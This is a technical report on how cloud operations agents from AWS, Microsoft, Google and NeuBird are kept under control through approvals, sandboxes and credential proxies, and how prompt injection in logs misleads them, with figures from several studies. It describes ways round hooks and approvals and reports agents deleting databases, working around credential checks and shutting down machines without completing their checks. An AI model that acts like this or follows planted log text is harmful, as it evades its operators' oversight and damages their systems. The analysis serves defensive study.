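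In Review mode, the agent needs approval for Azure infrastructure operations, such as restarting a service or resizing a machine. It can send emails, post in chat channels and query outside data sources without approval, although customers can add their own checks. Most of the actions that skip approval are minor, but they can still matter in an incident. In one of Microsoft's examples, an alert about high memory use arrives at 3:47 a.m. The agent acknowledges the alert in PagerDuty, investigates, proposes a restart and waits for approval. Acknowledging an alert normally stops PagerDuty from escalating it to the next engineer on the rota. If the person who should approve the restart is asleep, the acknowledgement may delay the repair more than the review does.

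The agent can also start automated GitHub workflows, which often deploy software. Starting a workflow doesn't appear to count as an Azure infrastructure operation, so the agent might be able to make a change through a deployment without the approval it would need to make the same change with an Azure command. A cautious operator would test this before relying on Review mode.

Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve actions. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes three lesser roles: a Reader can only view, a Standard User can chat with the agent and request actions, and an Author can build custom agents and response plans. An engineer can therefore request a repair and someone more senior can approve it. But whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an Administrator, and Administrators can also request repairs, so in a small team the same person may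 request and approve a repair.

The separation of roles has a larger gap. Neither Standard Users nor Authors can approve actions, but Standard Users can create scheduled tasks and Authors can write response plans. Both tasks and plans default to Autonomous mode, and the person who creates one chooses its mode. According to Microsoft's documentation of the roles, then, someone who can't approve a restart can set up the agent to perform restarts without anyone's approval. The agent's own permissions still limit what it can do, which is another reason to keep them narrow.

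### NeuBird and approval in milliseconds

Independent vendors also sell operations agents, and some give them a leading role in incidents. NeuBird AI introduced Incident Command at an AWS conference in December 2026. In this product, an agent does the job of the incident commander, the person who normally coordinates the response to an outage, and brings in people when it needs their judgment.

In *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, said in an interview that the company's agent can find a patch for a security flaw, build it and help roll it out autonomously. He said it does this in "milliseconds to seconds", under customers' policies and "with their approvals and gates".

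Nobody can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so either the stated time leaves out the wait for a person, or software is applying an approval rule that the customer set in advance. Such a rule can be a good control. Google's AI Operator works similarly, acting without asking in well-defined minor incidents. But this isn't what most people understand by approval, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor means. Ramakrishnan's description is also a sales claim, and it doesn't list the operations that the agent refuses.

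### What the shared choices suggest

AWS and Microsoft both let their agents read freely, require human approval for at least some changes, and block deletions entirely. A person must perform any deletion using their own access. The companies could have held deletions for approval instead, so they most likely expect people to approve some requests they shouldn't, and want those mistakes to be recoverable.

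The same rule would have prevented some accidents with coding agents. Amazon's employees say Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, which an agent under AWS's or Microsoft's restrictions could not have done. But the restrictions apply only to routes the developer controls. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in a file to send its request straight to the hosting company.

A ban on deletions can also miss irreversible changes. Cloud storage services let customers set an age at which the service deletes files automatically. Setting that age to one day is a configuration change, but the service will then delete nearly everything. Microsoft blocks commands that delete or remove, but apparently would not block this change if the agent's role allowed it. On AWS, the outcome would depend on whether the change is on the supported list.

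The refusal can also hinder repairs, because some ordinary repairs are deletions. Undoing the route that the agent created in Takayama's trial, for example, would mean deleting it. AWS's examples of deletions involve larger things, such as machines and databases, so the agent may be able to remove a route it has just added. If it can't, the person who approved the route will have to remove it by hand, possibly while the outage gets worse.

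The companies differ most over changes that nobody anticipated. AWS's agent can't make a useful repair if AWS hasn't listed the operation, as with the firewall rule. Microsoft's agent can make the repair, but it can also make a harmful change that Microsoft didn't think to block. Microsoft's choice seems defensible when the agent waits for approval, because a person sees each infrastructure change before it happens. It is much harder to defend in Autonomous mode, where the agent runs unforeseen commands without waiting for approval.

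### What a broad role leaves to the customer

AWS offers a ready-made policy for the action role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, which Takayama found broad compared with the care AWS had taken over read access. It allows every action on every resource, except in nine services that deal with accounts, identities and credentials, where it allows only eight read operations in total. Because the policy lists the services it excludes, it also covers any service AWS launches later, unless AWS adds that service to the exclusions. It does not exclude Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords, so with this role the list of supported operations determines whether a person can approve an operation there.

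If R contains everything in L, then R ∩ L is just L, and the operations that can run become (L ∩ A) \ D. The customer's role no longer affects which operations can run, and AWS sets the outer limit through its list and its refusals. When AWS adds an operation to the list, the agent can start proposing it in the customer's account without any change to the customer's role. A customer with a narrow role would have to widen the role first.

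AWS tells customers to limit the agent's role to the actions they want, and its older guidance on read access describes how. A policy can name individual operations, restrict them to resources whose names or labels match a pattern, or limit them to one region. For example, an operator could allow the agent only to create routes in a test network. If the role is too narrow, an operation fails after somebody has approved it. This is annoying during an outage, but people can see the failure, whereas they don't notice an overly broad role until something misuses it.

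Setting up the role correctly takes some skill. It needs a trust policy, which states who may use it, and AWS acknowledged in its October 2026 release notes that directed actions had been failing when the agent requested credentials. AWS now supplies a template with the right settings. Difficulties like this lead people to use whatever the console creates, in this case the broad policy.

AWS says its refusals apply to operations that the agent performs through AWS's own API. On GitHub or PagerDuty, the agent works with the permissions of the connection that the customer set up, so the customer has to decide how much that connection can do. A code change can also trigger a deployment that runs with the deployment system's credentials. An AWS session policy for the agent does not restrict those credentials.

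AWS also makes customers responsible for deciding who may use the agent, vetting any MCP servers they connect, and removing personal data from logs, because the agent does not filter it out of its summaries. Microsoft's customers must choose the scope of the agent's role, set the mode of each response plan and scheduled task, and decide who can create those plans and tasks. By default, neither agent can change anything at first. Once the customer enables changes with the ready-made settings, AWS's agent has a very broad role but still needs approval to make changes. Microsoft's agent may have a narrow role, but it does not need approval when a response plan starts it.

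## How are limits enforced where the agent cannot change them?

Permissions, blocked commands and approval rules limit an agent only if it can't tamper with the software that applies them. In the first design of Azure SRE Agent, the agent could tamper with that software. In August 2026 Microsoft published an account of how it had rebuilt the agent to move the controls out of reach. Microsoft says it has built a separate sandbox, network limits and a new way of handling credentials. It says it is testing a filter for secrets internally and is still building a guard that scores the risk of each change.

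### Why a rule next to the agent is weak

An instruction in the prompt is only text for the model to take into account. It makes a forbidden action less likely, perhaps much less likely, but cannot stop it if the model requests it anyway. Azure SRE Agent uploaded a screenshot to an outside service against its instructions because the network allowed the request. A guide in Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of posts about the product, likewise says that customers' own instructions guide the agent's behaviour, but its read-only permissions limit what it can do.

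A check in software is stronger because it can block a command. Many harnesses support hooks, small programs that inspect each command before it runs. But if a hook runs on the same machine as the agent's command shell, the agent may be able to read or edit the hook's code, stop the hook, or run the command in a way the hook doesn't cover. An agent can do this without malice. The agent that copied the harness's login procedure to renew its GitHub credential was only working around a fault.

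Sharing a machine also exposes credentials. Developers often store keys in environment variables, settings that a program receives when it starts and usually passes on to any program it launches. On Linux, code can read its own variables from /proc/self/environ, so a harness that launches model-written code may expose its keys to that code without anyone intending it.

Microsoft argues that better models will make mistakes rarer but won't reduce the damage one mistake can do. That seems right, and it is a reason to keep the controls outside the agent even when they rarely have to block it.

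### Two machines instead of one

Microsoft split the agent into two parts. The reasoning loop runs in a trusted runtime, along with the policy and the components that start tools and fetch credentials. Code that the model writes runs in the agent's own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The runtime sends work to the microVM through a narrow set of structured calls. The agent can change files, start processes and install packages inside the microVM, but none of the control software is on the microVM's disk.

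"Trusted" describes the software in the runtime, not the model's judgment. The model can still make a harmful request, but the code that approves or denies it is on a machine that model-written code can't reach.

Microsoft chose microVMs over containers because containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel flaw could let code escape from a container and take over the machine. Each microVM has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualisation hardware helps isolate it from the others. Escape is still possible in principle, but there is much less shared software to attack. Microsoft now sells the underlying technology separately as *Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*, so operators can use it for agents they build themselves.

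The separation has limits. Microsoft's *Security Overview* states that files stay in the sandbox between tool calls within a conversation, so a bad script left by one call remains available to later ones. Microsoft's *Network Requirements* explains that the sandbox runs terminal commands, Python code and local MCP servers, while the runtime handles built-in Azure tools and connections to remote MCP servers outside the sandbox. An operator who restricts only the sandbox leaves those tools and connections unrestricted.

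### Which traffic can leave

In the redesign, the network boundary around the microVM blocks all outgoing traffic except what someone has approved, and the model can't modify that boundary. The agent could still try to send a screenshot to a free text-recognition site, but the boundary would block the request.

According to Microsoft's *Network Controls*, a customer's agent runs by default in Unrestricted mode, in which it can reach any address on the internet. Microsoft recommends this mode only for short-term development or testing with no access to sensitive data. In Limited mode, the agent can reach only listed addresses. In Azure VNet mode, most of its traffic goes through the customer's network, where the customer's firewall applies.

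*Security Overview*, however, describes the sandbox's network access as limited to known service domains. Operators can check which description fits their own agent by asking it to fetch a harmless page from an unapproved site.

Azure VNet mode has exceptions too. Connectors, which link the agent to outside services, send their traffic over the public internet rather than through the customer's network. An Administrator can also route traffic for package downloads, code repositories and remote MCP servers around that network, so the customer's firewall doesn't inspect it. Microsoft provides a log of the requests that its network policy allowed or denied, but the log leaves out some connector and platform traffic.

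A list of approved destinations can't by itself prevent credential theft. An agent that submits code changes has to reach GitHub, where a stolen GitHub credential can be used. Malicious code could also publish the credential in a public file there without contacting an unapproved site. Microsoft therefore adopted a stricter rule that lets the sandbox use credentials without possessing them.

### One authenticated request

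Suppose the agent has found that a memory limit is too low and wants to send a corrected configuration file to a branch of the company's code repository. In Microsoft's design, the request goes through these steps:

1. The model asks to run git, the standard program for managing versions of code. The runtime accepts the call and starts git in the microVM.
2. Git asks for a credential in its usual way and receives a handle, a placeholder that GitHub would reject.
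3. Git sends its request with the handle where the credential should be. The request has to go through a proxy, a relay outside the microVM.
4. The proxy checks that the tool call is still active, that the request is going to the authorised repository, that the operation is the approved one, and that nobody has used the handle before.
5. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub.
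6. GitHub's reply goes back to git, and the handle stops working.

The real credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, or the model's context. A malicious package inside the microVM could copy the handle but could not use it from another machine, for another repository or after the request had finished. At worst, it might use the handle before git did, but only for the same operation on the same repository. The design also deals with the expired GitHub credential, because renewal now happens outside the microVM and the agent no longer has a login procedure to copy.

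The proxy has to read each request to check the repository and the operation. Traffic to GitHub is normally encrypted, so the proxy presumably decrypts it first. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) lists decryption as a feature of a similar product. Access to both real credentials and readable traffic makes the proxy a very valuable target for attackers. But it doesn't run model-written code, and engineers can review it like any other security software.

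*How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, from the chip company NVIDIA, recommends much the same combination: network traffic blocked by default, a credential proxy, and short-lived tokens in place of raw keys. This agreement suggests that the pattern is practical to build, but it is little evidence of how well any one version would withstand an attack.

Microsoft's security overview is less clear than its August account about what the tool receives. In the overview, Microsoft says that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token "to the tool process", but also that the proxy attaches the token and tool code never handles it directly. If a real token enters the process, code running there might copy it, and Microsoft's claim that theft is "structurally impossible" would be too strong. Ordinary tokens for the agent's Azure identity last about an hour, which is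 long enough to do damage with a stolen one.

The proxy also may not stop an agent from using a credential it finds in a file, as happened at PocketOS. Microsoft doesn't say whether the proxy rejects requests that carry a real credential from another source. If it forwards them to approved destinations, a token found in a file would still work.

### The confused deputy

Engineers with different permissions often share one operations agent, which can make the agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority to do something for a person who lacks that authority. A credential proxy doesn't solve this problem by itself.

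Suppose a junior engineer is allowed to chat with the agent but not to read the payment service's logs, which contain customers' names. The agent's identity has access to those logs. When the engineer asks why refunds are failing, the agent fetches the logs and quotes twenty entries in its answer. The log store correctly confirms that the agent has access, and the agent's software correctly confirms that the engineer can chat, but neither checks whether the engineer is allowed to read the logs.

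The engineer can also influence actions beyond their own permissions through the agent's memory. Suppose the engineer tells the agent that switching off the fraud checks fixes slow payments, which is true in the test environment, and the agent saves the advice. Weeks later, an administrator asks the agent to fix slow payments in production. The agent retrieves the advice and proposes switching off the checks. The engineer never had permission to do that in production, but their advice now influences a session that has it.

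Microsoft has a rule for this: the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. If U is the set of operations that the caller may perform and E is the set that can run in the session, the rule requires

E ⊆ U

The request for the payment logs fails this test because reading them is not in U. The memory case passes because the administrator is allowed to switch off the fraud checks. To prevent it, the system must also control whose notes can influence whose sessions. Microsoft's design therefore uses the caller's role to determine the session's tools, resources and credentials, and which memory it can read or write, before the model starts work.

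The documented roles fall short of this design. Microsoft says that users can chat without modifying shared behaviour, but it allows Standard Users to upload documents to the agent's knowledge base, connect code repositories and edit scheduled tasks, all of which may affect the agent's later work for other people.

According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a Standard User who creates a scheduled task through the API can't give it a more permissive mode than the agent's general one, which is Review by default. This limits a Standard User's ability to schedule restarts without approval, but it applies only when the user creates the task. Standard Users can also edit tasks, and an edited task keeps its mode, so they might be able to rewrite the instructions of a task that an Administrator had made Autonomous. Operators should test this before giving Standard Users access to such tasks.

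### Borrowing an Administrator's credentials

According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, Azure SRE Agent first tries each command with its own identity, whether in a chat, an incident or a scheduled run. The documented sequence checks the agent's roles but not the requester's Azure permissions. Since reads need no approval, the junior engineer in the example would apparently get the payment logs, which breaks the rule. An operator can avoid this by limiting a shared agent's read access to what its least privileged user has, or by running separate agents for sensitive systems.

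If Azure refuses the command, the agent can ask to repeat it with a person's credentials, which Microsoft calls on-behalf-of access. Suppose the junior engineer asks the agent to scale up a service, but the agent has only read access. The agent explains that Azure refused the command and shows a "Grant permissions" button that only an Administrator can use. If the Administrator agrees, the agent repeats the command with the Administrator's credentials. Microsoft notes that the command still fails if the Administrator isn't allowed to run it.

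A grant therefore exceeds the engineer's authority but never the Administrator's. That seems acceptable for a single command, because the Administrator has knowingly lent some authority, as a senior engineer might run a command for a colleague. Microsoft's design also allows explicit delegation.

The amount of authority is harder to defend. The request specifies a scope, which in Microsoft's example is management.azure.com, the address for managing Azure resources in general. Microsoft stores the Administrator's encrypted token on the approval record and, in what it calls a deep investigation, reuses it for every operation in the task. An Administrator who agrees to one scaling command may therefore also be lending credentials for later commands. Those commands may need their own approval in Review mode, but they can still use permissions that the agent does not have. The handle in the redesign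 works only once, for one operation.

Another Microsoft page, *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, says the agent does not keep the person's permissions and returns to its own identity after the operation. The two descriptions are compatible for a single command but not for a deep investigation. Until Microsoft reconciles them, an Administrator should assume a grant lasts for the whole task.

In November 2026 Microsoft previewed a version that follows the rule much more closely. A developer can open the agent from the web page of an application running on Azure Container Apps and ask it to investigate that application. The agent uses the developer's identity, asks permission before it reads anything, and can't make changes. The developer's credentials stay in the browser, and Microsoft deletes the sandbox when the session ends. But a person has to open each session, so the agent can't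 respond to an alert by itself.

### Separate identities and no standing access

Google bases its rules on the agent's identity instead of the caller's. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each agent to have a separate identity, strong authentication and on-demand access. The separate identity lets an operator cut off an agent without locking out an engineer, and tell their actions apart in a log. Because access is granted only on demand, an agent that goes wrong between tasks has no permissions to misuse.

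Azure SRE Agent meets the requirement for a separate identity. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identity*, Azure creates two identities with each agent, one that the customer manages and one for internal operations.

The agent only partly meets the requirement for on-demand access. Its tokens expire, but the roles behind them remain, so it can keep getting new tokens. Even the Reader permission level allows some changes, because it includes the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription. The agent could therefore hide an outage by closing the wrong alert, without touching the service that failed.

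On-behalf-of grants provide access on demand, but they use a person's credentials, which blurs the separation that Google wants. AWS comes closer to meeting both requirements because its agent makes changes with temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation.

A separate identity also doesn't show who asked for an action. When Azure SRE Agent investigates systems on AWS, AWS's audit log records every investigation under the same session name. The AWS customer can see that the agent made a call, but has to match the log against Azure's records to find out which incident or person prompted it.

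Google also requires that its infrastructure tools be incapable of taking down production on their own, whoever calls them, agent or engineer. This is useful when an agent with valid identity and access requests the wrong action.

### What still gets through

A command can return a secret as ordinary data. An agent that is allowed to read a configuration file will also read any password in it, and the credential proxy is not involved. This is how Azure SRE Agent saved a customer's credential in its memory. The filter that Microsoft is piloting removes secrets from a tool's output before the model receives it. It can remove only what it recognises, so a password that looks like an ordinary word may get past it. Microsoft also keeps conversation threads, which can include excerpts from query results, until someone deletes them. A secret that gets past the filter could therefore remain in a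 thread long after the incident.

An agent or a user may also be able to reach a forbidden result by another route. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through a different channel that bypassed its hooks, and it has closed that gap. Its documentation contains similar cases:

- A user with the Author role can't connect a code repository through the agent's web portal but can do so through Azure's general management interface. Microsoft calls the difference intentional but "surprising in practice".
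- An operator can set a Kubernetes cluster to accept connections only from listed network addresses. Azure also has a feature called RunCommand, which runs commands inside a cluster without a direct connection from the caller. In *Network Requirements*, Microsoft warns customers not to treat the address list as a limit on who can use it.
- A hook on the main agent can block the launch of a child agent, but Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* notes that the child doesn't inherit the hook. A customer who wants the same check on the child's actions has to arrange it separately.
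- A customer can write a policy that denies a tool everywhere, but a hook that returns "allow" overrides it. Only Administrators can create hooks, and Microsoft logs each override, but anyone who reads only the policy will get the wrong idea of what the agent can do.

Tools can also change after an operator has approved them. Microsoft found that an MCP server could expand its capabilities without notice, and that the protocol had no way to detect this. For example, a tool that reads support tickets might gain an option to close them. Microsoft says it has also closed this gap, but does not explain how. A harness could store a copy of each tool's description and stop using the tool if the description changed. That would miss a server that changed its behaviour but kept the old description, so the operator would still need to limit the server's credentials.

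Finally, an action can be wrong even when the agent is authorised to take it. Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks. It had permission to shut the machine down, so a sandbox and a credential proxy would have allowed the command. Microsoft intends the unfinished risk guard to catch such cases. For now, it says its production rule is human approval for every change, but its documentation gives Autonomous as the default for customers' response plans.

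## Can text in logs and tickets mislead an operations agent?

An outsider who plants text in data that an agent reads (prompt injection) may be able to steer the agent into a wrong action that it has permission to take. Operations agents are unusually exposed to this because much of what they read during an incident includes text that outsiders sent.

When a request to a web service fails, the service usually logs part of the request so that engineers can find the fault. The log entry may include the address requested, the username entered and the browser name sent with the request, all of which the sender controls. Tickets contain whatever the person reporting a problem writes. Tags, the short labels on cloud resources, are harder for outsiders to edit, but AWS warns that authorised users could plant instructions in tags as well as in logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*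 (2026) calls telemetry (logs, metrics and request traces) "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

An attacker can trigger errors whose log entries contain a false explanation and a suggested repair. The errors raise an alert, and the agent finds the explanation while investigating. Because the explanation seems to fit the errors, the agent accepts it and proposes or makes the repair, which makes the system easier to break into.

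The planted text can be false evidence instead of an order to the agent. Bilal and colleagues list false evidence as a separate threat from attacks through prompts. A false statement in a log about why a server is failing can mislead even an agent that ignores every command in the log.

### The 2025 study

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* as the first security analysis of operations agents. They tested two agent designs, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three sample applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site. The simulated attacker could use only the public interface and knew nothing about the agent. The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, downgrading a service to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting.

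Pasquini and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1, and the lowest rate for any pairing of design and model was 82%. A trial counted as a successful attack when the agent's final answer matched the attacker's repair, so these rates include bad recommendations as well as changes that an agent made.

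The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text. The successful texts looked like a diagnosis and were tailored to the application. Ten standard injections, which tell a model to ignore its instructions, all failed against the combination that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those runs.

The format of the telemetry also affected how often the attack succeeded. On the hotel site, text from outsiders appeared only in recorded web addresses, whose encoding garbled it. The agent ignored some of the garbled text, and the attack's success rate fell to 82%.

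### Tests on 2026 models

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on 9 and 10 April 2026, using 32 harmful texts planted in realistic cloud logs, build output and error reports, and 10 harmless texts for comparison. Each model received each text five times. The test harness intercepted the models' commands, so none ran. The table gives the results for the prompt that allowed the model to investigate and fix issues.

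| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any risky command | Issued a risky command after harmless text | Flagged the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% | 21% |
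| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% | 72% |

The best models in this test rarely followed planted commands, whereas every combination in the 2025 study usually followed them. Some of that difference comes from the tests, as GPT-4o scored 96% in one study and 53% in the other. Shah required an exact match with the planted command and wrote the texts by hand, while Pasquini and colleagues tailored theirs to each application. The rates for the two Claude models might be higher with tailored text. Newer models may do better, but the models in Shah's test differ so much that an operator needs results for the one its agent uses.

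Sonnet's rate of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. Shah calculates an upper limit of 2.3% by treating the 160 trials as independent, but they used only 32 different texts. If the texts are the independent units, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/32), or about 11%. An attacker can also try more than once. At Opus's rate of 9%, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 60% of the time, though repeating a text that the model always rejects would not help.

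Sonnet never issued the planted command, but it issued some other risky command in 19% of trials with planted text, compared with none after harmless text. So the planted text probably affected its behaviour. Opus issued risky commands about as often after harmless text as after planted text, which suggests it was generally ready to act. Llama issued risky commands after 44% of the harmless texts. Some of those texts described repairs that someone had already completed, and an agent that repeats old commands because it finds them in a log is dangerous even without an attacker.

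Models sometimes acted on an attack even after recognising it. In one case, Gemini removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

When Shah told the models to report their findings and not to carry out repairs, seven of the eight issued the planted command in at most 2% of trials, but Llama issued it in 30%. The instruction is worth including for an agent that only investigates, but it can't help one whose job is to make repairs. Shah didn't test commercial operations agents, which often have narrower tools than the study's unrestricted command line.

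### AWS's four safeguards

In its security documentation from June 2026, AWS lists four safeguards against prompt injection for AWS DevOps Agent.

**Limited writes.** AWS counted the agent's read-only tools as a safeguard before it introduced directed actions. Customers who turn those on rely instead on approval, AWS's supported list and its refusals. Limits are stricter in the sandbox where the agent runs code it has written, and calls to AWS from there can only read, according to AWS's release notes.

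The agent can't act outside the accounts and roles the customer assigned to it. This keeps an attack from spreading to other accounts but doesn't protect the account under investigation.

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case malicious or harmless. AWS says its classifiers detect and stop injections before they affect the agent, but gives no detection rate alongside the claim. According to its document history, AWS also added instructions on 2 November for turning a "content safety guardrail" on or off. An operator should check whether the guardrail is on and ask whether it inspects logs.

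The agent records each reasoning step and action in a journal and can't edit entries afterwards, so an attacker can't use the agent to erase the evidence. But a misled agent also records its false diagnosis, and engineers may not read the journal until the damage is done.

AWS has since added more ways for outside text to reach an agent. From 14 September, customers could set a custom agent to start when an event occurs in a connected service and to receive part of the event's content. If outsiders can cause that event, they may be able to choose when the agent runs and some of what it reads. AWS's agent also builds memories from past investigations, so a false diagnosis might influence later investigations unless someone corrects it.

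### Can a customer supply only trusted data?

AWS makes customers responsible for ensuring that all connected sources contain "trusted data that is unlikely to be used to attempt prompt injection attacks". It also asks them to let only trusted users access the systems that produce logs and tickets.

A company can do this for an internal payroll system that only its employees use, but not for a public website, where anyone can send a bad request. The log is useful partly because it records what they sent. The company could stop recording those details, but its engineers would lose evidence they sometimes need, perhaps even to recognise the attack.

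AWS takes a similar position on Amazon Bedrock, its service for building applications on AI models. *Prompt injection security* says that customers are responsible for preventing injection because they write the application. That reasoning is weaker for AWS DevOps Agent, because AWS builds that application and decides how logs reach the model. Many customers with public services can't meet AWS's condition as written. It would be more workable for customers to identify the fields that outsiders can fill and for AWS to handle those fields safely.

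### Does approval contain the damage?

The usual reply is that a misled agent can do only what its permissions and an approver allow. AWS advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions cover, and to design controls accordingly. Shah recommends narrow permissions, approval for every change, and a separate check on each proposed command.

In the formula for AWS's agent, E = (R ∩ L ∩ A) \ D, planted text can't expand the role (R) or the supported list (L), or remove anything from the refusals (D). But it can influence the approvals (A), because people approve changes based on what the agent tells them. If the approver accepts every proposal, the bound becomes (R ∩ L) \ D.

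That is still a limit, but the refusals in D mostly concern deletions, and none of the three harmful repairs in the 2025 study deletes anything. Weakening a security setting looks like ordinary maintenance, and no one has to approve the change when Azure SRE Agent runs in Autonomous mode.

An agent can also make a false diagnosis more convincing than the attacker could. In one run, Pasquini and colleagues planted a claim that a web server was out of date. The agent looked up the server's exact version, which the planted text had not mentioned, and cited it to support the claim. An engineer would see a correct detail that outsiders weren't supposed to know. Pasquini and colleagues warn that such details would help a bad repair pass review, which is plausible, but they didn't test it with human reviewers.

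*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found that text planted in security logs corrupted a model's summaries much more easily than its classifications or recommended responses. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, with 200 logs in each condition. If the result holds for stronger models, approvers who read only the summary are relying on the part of the agent's output that is easiest to corrupt.

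Approvers can partly protect themselves by reading the original log entry, where a paragraph of repair advice in a username field should look strange. They can also check the claimed cause against a source that outsiders can't write to, such as the server's configuration. Both checks take time during an outage, and approvers may not do them reliably.

### What each defence guarantees

Filters cannot be relied on to catch harmful text. In the 2025 study, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of the tailored text, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85% of it. A year later, Shah found that Microsoft's filter and an open-source one each caught one of the 32 harmful texts, and Google's caught none. The same filters recognised the texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. AWS's Bedrock filter never examined the logs because it did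 not inspect the results of tool calls. Filters are inexpensive and rarely raised false alarms in these tests, so they are worth using, but they do not justify giving an agent more authority.

Separating data from instructions can give more protection, depending on how it is done. Telling a model to treat logs as data addresses planted instructions but not false evidence. Some defences instead restrict an agent to an expected course of action, but Pasquini and colleagues argue that these suit incident response poorly because an investigation has no fixed course.

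Their own defence, AIOpsShield, keeps outsiders' text away from the model. Before deployment, the operator sends harmless marker text through the application's public interface and finds every place it appears in the telemetry. The software then builds templates for those entries. When the agent requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused hundreds of errors. Engineers can still read the original.

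AIOpsShield stopped every attack in the study. It also barely reduced the agent's success when there was no attack. Over 36 runs without an attack, the agent succeeded 18 times without the defence and 17 times with it. But those runs covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. An agent investigating a service that crashes on one unusual input would probably need to see that input.

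The defence keeps planted text in telemetry from reaching the model, provided that the operator has found every field outsiders can fill and the templates match every entry. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some logs have too little structure for a template, and that an attacker who compromises one of the agent's tools can bypass the defence. Tickets are harder to protect because replacing a customer's description of a fault with a label would leave the agent with nothing to investigate. Outsiders can also still influence the numbers in telemetry, for example by causing a flood of failed logins.

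Removing the agent's power to make changes gives the strongest guarantee. If the provider refuses every change the agent requests, no text in a log can make the agent change the infrastructure. The agent's diagnosis may still be wrong, and a person may act on it. The agent may also leak what it reads if it can reach the outside world.

Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend that no single agent have access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. An operations agent often has all three. An operator could divide the work by having one agent read the logs and choose a repair from a short fixed list, and having separate software carry it out. Planted text could still make the agent choose the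 wrong repair, but it could not add a repair to the list. However, the agent could no longer devise a repair for an incident that nobody had foreseen.

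## How can a change be checked beforehand and undone afterwards?

An agent limited to a short list of repairs can still choose the wrong one. Operators therefore need ways to check a change before it takes effect and to reverse it if it makes matters worse.

A change's risk is hard to judge from the command alone. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested an operations agent on 18 simulated incidents and found that restarting the failing programs cleared the alerts in eight of the incidents. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, let a model respond to a memory leak without any checks. The model restarted the leaking service, which disrupted three downstream services.

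Microsoft argues that the risk depends on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Shutting down a disposable test machine is routine, but shutting down a machine that other services depend on may cause an outage. The risk also depends on whether the agent has confirmed that the machine is unresponsive or has only failed to get an answer from a check.

Whether a change is safe also depends on the state of the rest of the system. Suppose three sites can each handle 100 units of traffic and each is handling 60. If an agent drains one, the other two handle 90 each. At a busier hour, when each site is handling 70, the same drain leaves the others with 105 each, which is more than they can handle.

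### One mitigation through Google's gateway

At Google, AI Operator does not run its own repairs. It sends them to a separate gateway, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues variously call Actus, the Actuation Agent and the Mitigation Safety Verification Agent. A request to drain a site would go roughly as follows:

1. Actus gives AI Operator a list of the mitigation tools available in the current situation, such as draining traffic or adding capacity.
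2. AI Operator asks Actus to evaluate a drain. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a specific plan.
3. Actus performs a dry run, a request that reports what the change would do without making it.
4. Actus checks that the drain addresses an open incident and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it.
5. Actus checks that the remaining sites have enough capacity and that the drain is within a global rate limit. It refuses a drain that breaks these rules.
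6. If the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2, which means that an engineer has to approve it. Otherwise it carries out the drain.
7. Actus keeps polling the infrastructure to find out whether the drain worked.

AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents but needs approval for critical operations. Because of step 6, an incident that looked minor at the start can require approval a minute later because something else has failed.

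The check for other actions guards against mistakes that can't be seen in any single request. If three sites each handle 60 units, two agents could each conclude that draining one site was safe. If they drained different sites at the same moment, the last site would receive 180 units. Rate limits cap the damage from an agent that keeps repeating a bad repair, but they also slow a good agent down in a large outage that needs many repairs at once.

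The check for an open incident is weaker because an operations agent is nearly always working on one. It is more useful against an agent that changes production for some other reason, such as the agent at PocketOS that deleted a live database during a routine job in staging.

Google also has an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which engineers can use to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents. Pausing halfway through a repair is risky. For example, a common way to replace a faulty program is to stop all running copies, patch it, and start the copies again. A pause after the first step leaves the service offline. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Actus handles a half-finished change.

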